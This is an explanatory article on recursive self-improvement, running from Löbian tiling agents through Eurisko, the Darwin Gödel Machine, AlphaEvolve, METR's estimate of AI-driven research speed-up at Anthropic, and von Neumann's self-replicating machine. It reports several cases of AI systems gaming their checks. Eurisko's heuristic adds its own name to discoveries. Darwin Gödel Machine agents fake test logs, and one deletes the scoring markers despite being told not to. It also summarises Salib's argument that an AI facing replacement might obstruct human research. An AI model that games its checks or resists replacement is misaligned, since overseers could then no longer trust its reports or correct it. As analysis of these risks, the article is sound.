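Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent *tiles* if it can approve a successor that works on the same principles, that successor can approve another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system that the action will achieve its goal.

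Suppose this agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule but is more intelligent. It can't work out in advance what the successor will do. If it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains in introducing a paper on the problem. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sponsored much of this work.) The agent therefore has to reason in general terms:

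1. The successor will take an action *b* only if T proves that *b* achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve G.

The agent's own proofs are in T, so to prove line 2 it has to prove □(*b* → G) → (*b* → G) in T for every action *b* that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only for actions that it already proves will achieve G. If T could prove the formula for all actions, it would also prove that every action achieves G, even the foolish ones. The agent can therefore approve the successor only by finding a separate proof for each action the successor might take, which defeats the purpose of building something more intelligent.

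A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle whenever the benefit of a rewrite depends on proofs the new version has not found yet. But this obstacle applies to a very high standard of trust. Mathematicians rely on their own future proofs, and those of their students, without having proved that their reasoning is sound.

### Ways around the obstacle and their costs

One solution is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉ without having to vouch for its own system, because T₁₀₀ includes the axiom that whatever T₉₉ proves is true. But each generation can prove less than the one before, even if it is more intelligent in other ways, and after 100 generations the agent using T₀ can't approve a successor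 of this kind. Starting from a higher number allows more generations, but the sequence still ends at T₀.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers using the second agent only as a theorem-proving assistant that can think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. It might be free to replace its proof searcher, for example, but not the short program that checks each proof before the machine acts. A careless searcher would then be as safe as a brilliant one. But the checker would never improve, and the machine couldn't act on any insight the checker couldn't confirm.

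Other results depend on a convenient environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) reports that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove that their environment has certain helpful properties. It shows that causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what, can provide such an environment if they have a particular structure. The real world may not have that structure, and an agent would have trouble proving that it did.

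An agent could also adopt an axiom that it can trust future versions of itself that use the same proof system. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a version of the *procrastination paradox* to show that this reasonable-looking axiom is too powerful and can justify terrible decisions.

Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button eventually, and each day's agent hands over to an identical agent the next day. Monday's agent considers waiting. It knows that Tuesday's agent will press the button or wait only after proving that someone will press it on Tuesday or later, and it trusts such proofs. It concludes that the button will be pressed even if it waits, so it waits. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so does every later agent. The button is never pressed, even though every agent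 has proved that it will be.

The forum discussion *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the mistake to a chain of reasoning with no base case. Every agent relies on the next to press the button, so none presses it. If the chain has to end, the last agent has nobody to rely on and must press the button. One participant therefore doubted that the paradox matters in any finite setting. A deadline removes the literal paradox, but the paradox still shows that the trust axiom can lead an agent to prove something false.

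Yampolskiy describes a more practical version of the problem, in which a system could put off a provably good change to its code forever because the change would be just as good tomorrow and waiting might be safer. Even a small penalty for each day of delay would favor making the change now.

### Trusting future beliefs without proof

An agent may not need certainty about its successor. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it has more time to think and sees more proofs. Such an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, can trust its future beliefs in the following sense, where φ is a statement:

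P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95, approximately.

Suppose a system currently gives a statement φ a probability of 10%. Asked how likely φ would be if the system later gave it a probability above 95%, the system answers at least 95%, which means it expects its beliefs to change only for good reasons.

A logical inductor can trust its later beliefs without the contradiction that Löb's theorem produces because the trust is approximate and allows for exceptions. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, φ is false, and a logical inductor told this gives φ a very low probability. If it is told only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the trust property gives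 the present reasoner access to its later beliefs with only limited precision, which prevents the paradox from causing a contradiction.

The guarantee holds in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that might take, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also covers only the beliefs that the same algorithm will reach after more computation. A redesigned successor might run a different algorithm, and the theorem doesn't cover how the successor would act on its beliefs.

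A theory of self-improving agents would have to cover actions as well. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the usual theory assumes an agent stands outside its environment and can model it in every detail. An agent that builds its own successor is part of its environment and cannot model all of it. Demski's *Understanding Trust* has since sketched basic tiling results for agents that choose actions by expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes. This is closer to how a practical system might decide than a rule that demands proof of success, which MIRI itself thought real agents were unlikely to follow.

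### What tests can establish

Testing is practical for developers, but it cannot give certainty. Suppose they pick *n* tasks at random from the work a new version will face, and it completes all of them. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the new version fails less than once in a thousand tasks. They have learned very little about a disaster that happens once in a million tasks, and nothing about tasks of a different kind.

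Small improvements are hard to tell from luck. If the old version completes 700 of 1,000 tasks and the new one completes 720 of another 1,000, a gap that large would appear about a third of the time even if the two were equally good. If each version attempted 10,000 tasks and the success rates were still 70% and 72%, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 500.

A self-improving system would also run such comparisons over and over. If it tries 1,000 worthless changes, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it will adopt about 50. If each rewrite it adopts has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault, the chance of at least one fault after 100 rewrites is 63%. Yampolskiy compares the build-up of these faults to that of mutations in living things and warns that they could eventually damage the system's ability to judge its later versions. Proofs don't have this weakness,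 since a long chain of valid steps from true axioms is as certain as a short one.

Yampolskiy also regards testing for intelligence above the tester's own level as an unsolved problem. An examiner has to know the right answer or be able to recognise it. Game scores, running times and proof checkers avoid this problem, even for a system that is better than any person. But if a system proposes a 20-year research strategy that no expert fully understands, the experts can't tell whether it is brilliant or subtly wrong. They may reward whatever persuades them, and a system can learn to game such a test.

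Goals are even harder to test than skills, because systems with different goals can behave identically throughout a test. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and the AI earned a reward only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was the best strategy. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. It had learned to pursue keys, at least in part, and nothing in its training environment could have revealed this.

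### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses experiments like this one to argue that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason to hesitate as people do, because the more capable system might not share its goals. This challenges the usual view that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to improve itself, since a more capable system would achieve the goal more fully. Salib uses words such as "fear" for AI only metaphorically. His argument requires an AI to act as if it had goals, whatever is going on inside it.

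His example is an AI that people trained to make paper clips. If it trains its successor with the same reward, it may not pass on its goal. If the reward counts only the clips that each system makes itself, the successor becomes a competitor for metal. Even if they share a single reward, the successor may learn a different goal from it. The original AI, trained on bending wire, may have come to value bending for its own sake. Its successor may discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. The redesign would then make more clips but fail by the original's standards. The original also cannot simply copy its real goal across, because the goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody, including the AI, knows how to interpret.

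Whether such an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and *aligning* a successor (making sure the successor has the intended goals). It has a reason to hold back if it recognises the danger before it can align a successor, but not if it can align one first. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest and alignment the hardest, because most people can follow the argument for the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off when AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

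So far, AI systems have had little say in whether to build their successors. They now do much of that work because people tell them to. This doesn't refute Salib, who was writing about AIs that act on their own goals and excluded narrow tools that people use to improve AI. But his argument offers little protection while people decide to build the next system.

Critics have replied that many improvements don't put an AI's goals at risk, such as running on faster processors, making more copies of itself or speeding up its code. Salib answers that copies might compete with one another, that obtaining better hardware could mean building a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running thousands of times faster might develop new priorities. His answer is weakest for software, because an AI might be able to prove that a rewrite is safe if it gives exactly the same outputs in less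 time. But such gains tend to run out, as they do for the optimising compiler, and a new training run carries the full risk to the system's goals.

An AI might also solve the alignment problem for itself. Salib accepts that it would then improve itself, but expects people to have a fair chance of solving the problem first, since they and the AI would be about equally capable. The AI's solution wouldn't make it any safer for people, because it would preserve the AI's goals, whatever they were. Some critics add that a simple goal may be easier to pass on than a complicated one. If so, an AI whose only goal was to make paper clips might be able to improve itself without risking its goal sooner than an AI with something like human values could. But it isn't clear that simplicity helps when the goal is hard to identify in the AI's weights.

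The AI also doesn't need a complete solution if the alternative is worse. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he argues that this gives an AI a reason to obstruct human research. It could equally give the AI a reason to risk self-improvement. If an AI expects its developers to replace it within a year with a model that doesn't share its goals, and it could build a successor with a 60% chance of sharing them, doing so would look better by its own standards than waiting.

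## The intelligence-first route and AI that does AI research

A program on the intelligence-first route repeatedly proposes a change to some software, makes the change, tests the result, and keeps it if the test goes well. It uses each outcome to propose the next change. If the software is part of the program itself or of its successor, each cycle can make the next one more productive. In every system built so far, people have kept some part of the cycle fixed.

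### Eurisko and the idea of a seed AI

In the mid-1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics using about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It started from simple ideas about sets and reached multiplication and prime numbers. Its discoveries then slowed because its heuristics suited sets better than numbers and it could not write new ones.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could write new heuristics. As he explained in *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), it stored each heuristic as a record, with separate entries for when to use it, what to do and how useful it had been. Mathematical ideas had the same format, so a heuristic that changed ideas could also change heuristics. One heuristic amounted to "if something is occasionally useful but usually a waste of time, make more specialised versions of it". Suppose the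 heuristic "try extreme cases" helps once in 20 attempts. Eurisko could write one version for functions with a single input and another for functions with two, try both, and then use the more successful one more often. The specialising heuristic could even be applied to itself.

In 1981, Lenat entered Eurisko's designs in a national tournament of a war game in which players build fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. The program had simulated thousands of battles and settled on a swarm of small, slow, heavily armed ships, which won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the first win, since he had gone through the results each morning and thrown out the bad ideas.

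One of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly reached almost the highest possible worth score, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. It was searching for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko's heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat eventually stopped them from changing a small core of it.

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown blamed much of the programs' trouble on notation. AM wrote mathematical ideas as very short programs, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea. Its heuristics were much longer programs, and a small change usually broke them. Eurisko divided each heuristic into separate entries, which made useful changes more likely, but people had to find a suitable notation for each new subject. Eurisko could not improve the notation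 or its protected core by itself.

Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). A *seed AI* is a program designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. It can start out much less intelligent than a person if it can improve its own design. Eurisko edited a heuristic and observed whether the new version did better. A seed AI would understand the purpose of each part of its code, so it could look for a better way to serve that purpose. Yudkowsky suggested giving it a sense for code, comparable to human sight.

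Nobody has built a seed AI to this plan. Current systems start from language models that learned to program from huge amounts of human-written code. These models can read and improve ordinary software very well, but their own abilities lie in billions of weights that neither they nor their developers can read as they read code. Most self-improving systems therefore leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the code around the model.

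### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine works in this way, using tests where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would demand proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with a single coding agent. The agent consisted of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a short program that gave the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeated the following steps 80 times:

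1. A fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. The strongest agents go on to a total of 200.

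On SWE-bench, a test that uses real bug reports from open-source projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. For example, the new agents could view part of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The search had partly favored agents that got lucky on those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench result also comes from a subset, so it may be somewhat too high, though luck can't explain a gain of 30 points.

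In the most important experiment for recursive self-improvement (RSI), the original agent made all the changes, however good its offspring had become. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. When the improved agents made the changes instead, progress lasted longer and went further. This is direct evidence, on a small scale, that improving a system helped it make further improvements. It doesn't show acceleration, because the loop could keep going without speeding up.

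The archive also mattered. In another run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system always modify its latest working version, and a single bad change held back all later versions. In the full run, the best agent's line of descent twice passed through an agent that scored worse than its parent. A system that kept only its current best version would have missed that path.

The new code also helped models that had not helped write it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the best agent's. The benefits carried over less evenly to other tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

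The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the same underlying model, tests and rule for choosing parents throughout. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ability limits the whole system, and they suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training code to produce a new model. Since then, AI companies have brought scores on SWE-bench close to 100%, mainly by training better models.

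The system also gamed its tests. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, described two cases in its 2025 announcement. In one, an agent faked a log of tests on its code, then took the log as proof that the code worked. The researchers tried to use the loop to fix such false reports, scoring agents with a program that looked for special markers in the record of each tool's use. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. They were able to trace the change afterwards through the archive.

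Later systems have changed some of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 successor, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two others. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself during a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by judging each agent on all its descendants rather than on its own score alone. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks might have offspring that solve 60%, while one that solves 50% might have offspring that never do better. The first is more valuable for RSI, but the older rule would tend to favour the second.

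### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar loop to other software. A person marks the part of a program that may change and supplies a second program that scores the result. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program runs each new version, and a database keeps a varied selection of the good versions. The prompts for the next edits include some of these versions and their scores.

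AlphaEvolve made Google's computing more efficient in several ways. It found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet of a million machines, that would equal the capacity of 7,000. AlphaEvolve also sped up a *kernel*, a small program that carries out a basic calculation on a chip, in this case a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. It found a better way to break the calculation into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also simplified part of a circuit, a result that belongs to the chip route.

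The kernel result creates a feedback loop, because a Gemini model reduced the time needed to train later Gemini models. But the effect is small. Running 23% faster cuts a kernel's time by about 19%, so an overall saving of 1% suggests that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. A 100-day training run would finish one day earlier, and even an infinitely fast kernel would save only about five days.

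While AlphaEvolve ran, its Gemini models, scoring programs and search procedure stayed fixed. It could benefit from its own discoveries only after Google had trained and installed a new model, which took months. AlphaEvolve had the great advantage of working only on things a computer could measure. A kernel is better if it runs faster and still gives the right answers, but few questions in AI research have such a simple test.

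### How much AI research Anthropic has automated

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, so in their case the weights do change from one cycle to the next. According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

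Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, concluded that eight times as much code means each researcher gets at least twice as much done overall, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

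Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. If writing took no time, the whole job would be five times as fast, and only faster review could speed it up further. Anthropic now also has Claude review each proposed change. When the company ran this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful because the company's engineers had missed those bugs, but it is far from making human review unnecessary.

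Research is harder to automate than programming, but Claude has made progress on it too. In one project, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents came up with the hypotheses and experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

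Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement in the middle of a project. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the answer from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, although it depends on Claude judging the answers of Claude models fairly.

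Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models by September 2026. "Leading" meant it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR tested whether AI speeds up software developers by choosing at random which tasks they could use it for. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken. In February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that its results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit.

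Surveys are easier to run but hard to trust. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate their own speed-up accurately.

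On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate based on the models' test results instead. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Anthropic combines many test results into a single capability score for each model. METR compared how fast this score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

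The result depends a good deal on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

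Scores could also be rising faster for reasons other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9.

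Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help its competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the scores of newer, unreleased models make this much less plausible. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work.

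Whether AI has made research slightly less or slightly more than twice as fast has practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the report was less definite, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's November assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

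The gains shrink as the measures get closer to what matters for RSI. Claude made a small training program run 52 times as fast, engineers added eight times as much code, researchers thought they produced four times as much, and the models improved about twice as fast. The dates and methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the decline makes sense, because a better model also requires computing power, long training runs and good decisions about what to try, and faster programming doesn't directly provide any of these.

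### Whether models can judge research

A system that runs the whole loop has to decide which experiments are worth the time and money. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, and a model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

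The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Guessing would give 50%, and none of the other 18 models was clearly better than guessing. Even the 60% may be partly luck, because if 19 models each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would reach 60% about half the time. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, so it may have had some real ability.

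Some of the errors had little to do with research quality. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which suggests that better instructions or training could close part of the gap.

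Models that improve on general tests of AI agents don't seem to automatically improve at this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues place them among the leading models on those tests.

The test is limited because it measures agreement with researchers rather than the success of the research. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the higher figure comes from pairs on which at least one of them was very sure. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers could therefore score poorly, although nothing suggests this happened.

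Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a test that comes closer to real research. AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and the papers' authors graded their work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at the research. They had trouble deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they kept following approaches that had clearly failed. They also had to judge for themselves whether each attempt was better than the last, whereas the Claude agents that did so well on weak supervision could check a score.

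Poor judgement does more harm in an automated loop than in a single project. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents without a reliable way to reject bad ideas at the start could multiply flawed research instead of speeding up good research. But a loop can tolerate many bad ideas if they are cheap to test. If one idea in 100 works and each test costs $10, each success costs a system with no judgement about $1,000. If each test is a $1 million training run, each success costs about $100 million, and choosing well becomes very valuable.

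### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Even a clear score helps only if a high score means good work. The agent that deleted the code for the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

Even rare cheating matters, because self-improvement loops make many attempts and keep the ones with the highest scores. If each attempt had a 2% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts would be 87%. An honest attempt might raise a score from 70% to 72%, while a successful cheat could raise it to 100%, so the loop would keep the cheat. The cheating agent would then be a likely parent of later agents in an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

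Cheating might also spread between agents that work together. If thousands of agents build on one another's code and notes, a trick that one of them finds could end up in the work of many others. A company that tested its agents only one at a time would miss this risk.

Developers can respond by hiding the scoring program, checking results on new tasks or having people read the winning code. Lenat's protected core was an early version of the first approach. All three keep part of the loop out of the system's control, and the last makes human review a bottleneck again.

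### The "self" and the people in the loop

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is a few files of code around a model that someone else built. At Anthropic, it is the company, including its employees, computers and tests as well as Claude. Following a recent technical paper, Salvaggio also argues that every self-improvement loop depends on a signal that replaces human judgement, and that a signal that works for one task may not work for another. A test suite can replace a programmer's opinion of a bug fix, but not a researcher's opinion of which problem to study.

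Salvaggio also doubts that many agents with the same training would provide enough variety. He compares them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, looping the sound until it becomes noise. This is a problem for Hall's idea of a community of AI scientists, which was supposed to succeed because its members would have different biases. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights. Different instructions and experimental results would make them diverge somewhat, and a company could mix several models, but nobody has shown that this would match the variety of a human research field.

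Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), argue that developers should deliberately keep people involved in AI research. Their goal, which they call *co-improvement*, is to build AI that is good at working with people at every stage of research, from choosing the problem to interpreting the results, instead of AI that does research alone. Developers would measure and train this skill directly, as they have done with programming. Weston and Foerster expect teams of people and AI to make faster progress than AI alone, because the two are good at different things, and to be safer, because people would still understand the research and be able to steer it.

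The TASTE results support the first reason for now, since people still seem to choose research projects better than models do. But this advantage could disappear as models improve, and each person can supervise only a limited number of agents. If AI working alone became clearly faster, a company that kept people in every decision would risk falling behind one that did not. The second reason, safety, would still apply, but keeping people involved would then slow the research.

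## The self-replication-first route and machines that build copies

On this route, a machine copies itself before it has much intelligence, and its copies can inherit changes. Von Neumann worked out how to organise such a machine in the late 1940s. Inventors have since built physical devices that copy themselves in a limited sense, but people have always had to supply the most complicated parts.

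### Von Neumann's machine

In the lectures published as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. He thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough, and in 1948 he had described eight of them to a group of friends. Four handle signals, one is a rigid girder, one welds, one cuts, and one is a "muscle" that contracts when it receives a signal. The machine catches parts that drift into it and identifies them by testing them, for example by stimulating a part to see whether it contracts like a muscle.

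The machine's instructions also consist of parts. They take the form of a long chain of girders, in which a link with a side piece stands for 1 and a link without one stands for 0. This chain is the *description*, and it lists the steps for building a particular machine. Three components use it:

- The *constructor*, A, follows any description step by step and builds the machine it describes.
- The *copier*, B, duplicates any description link by link, without carrying out the instructions in it.
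- The *controller*, C, switches A and B on at the right times, attaches a description to each new machine and cuts the two loose.

Together, these components form a *universal constructor*, which can build any machine made from the available parts if it has a description of that machine. None of the three can reproduce alone. A can build machines but can't give them descriptions, B can copy only chains, and C mostly just sends signals to the other two.

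The machine reproduces when its description is a description of A + B + C. One full cycle goes as follows:

1. C starts B, which makes three copies of the description and uses up the original.
2. C starts A, which follows one of the copies and builds a new A + B + C, using up that copy as it goes.
3. C attaches the second copy to the new machine and releases it.
4. The original machine keeps the third copy. There are now two complete machines, and each can start again at step 1.

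Von Neumann's version makes only two copies of the description. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, showed that this leaves the original machine without one. It can build one new machine but no more, so there is never more than one machine able to reproduce. With three copies, the number of machines doubles every cycle and passes 1,000 after ten cycles.

### Why the description doesn't have to describe itself

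The description is part of the machine, so it raises the same regress as a program's model of itself. Suppose A, B and C have 1,000 parts between them and each part takes ten links of chain to describe, so the description is 10,000 links long. If A also had to build the chain from the description, the description would need 100,000 more links to describe the first 10,000, then another million to describe those, and so on without end.

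The copier, B, removes this problem because it duplicates a chain of any length by repeating one simple operation. A never has to build a chain, so the description can stay at 10,000 links. Like the text in a quine, the chain is used in two ways, as instructions for A to follow and as something for B to copy.

In Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate*, Moshe Sipper and James Reggia compare the copier to a photocopier in an architect's studio. The builders of a second studio follow the blueprint, which includes the photocopier, and then copy the blueprint and leave the copy in the new studio.

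Von Neumann also addressed the suspicion that his argument was circular because C controls the building of a machine that includes C. He had defined A, B and C to work for any machine X before he chose A + B + C as X, so the definitions did not depend on that choice.

He considered a machine that would inspect an object directly and build another like it, without a stored description. He thought this would be harder. The parts of a machine connect in every direction, which makes it difficult to keep track of which ones have been inspected, whereas the parts of a chain come in a single order.

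### Changes that offspring inherit

A machine that only copied itself would have no other use, so von Neumann added a fourth component, D, which can be any device that plays no part in copying, such as a drill. The machine is now A + B + C + D, and its description covers all four.

Suppose a random change to the description turns the instructions for D into instructions for a slightly different device, D′. In the next cycle, A builds D′ from the altered description, and B copies that description. The offspring therefore has both D′ and the instructions for building it, and passes both on to its descendants.

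Both halves are necessary. If someone bolted a better drill onto the machine without changing the description, A would go on building the old drill. For the same reason, the machine doesn't pass on damage, and it can't pass on anything it learns unless that gets into the description.

Changes to the instructions for A, B or C usually end the line of descent, because the offspring can't complete the next cycle. If those three components took up 90% of the description, nine out of ten random changes would fall in their instructions. Von Neumann accepted that most mutations would be lethal, as he believed they were in living things, and was satisfied that some would not be.

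D is also the part that can most easily become more complex in later machines. The constructor can build a larger D without becoming larger itself, because it only follows a longer list of steps. Whether random changes to D would ever produce a capable designer depends on what selection favours.

### The parallel with DNA

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared the description to genes and the copier to whatever duplicates genetic material in a cell. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, and biologists later found that cells do use their DNA in two ways. Structures called ribosomes build proteins by following copies of the genes. Before a cell divides, enzymes called DNA polymerases duplicate the DNA, whatever it codes for.

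Ellery (2018), in *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph to thrive on the moon*, calls the ribosome the cell's universal constructor. The term slightly overstates what a ribosome does, since it makes only proteins, but those proteins make or assemble most of the rest of the cell. Von Neumann's D corresponds to everything a cell makes that has no direct role in copying.

Von Neumann recognized that the comparison with genes is imperfect, because his description specifies every step, while he thought genes probably contained only "general pointers, general cues". *The Next Evolution* adds that his machine builds a finished adult, whereas an animal or plant passes on instructions that let an embryo build itself. An organism can therefore adjust its development to its surroundings, which von Neumann's machine can't do.

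### The design on a computer

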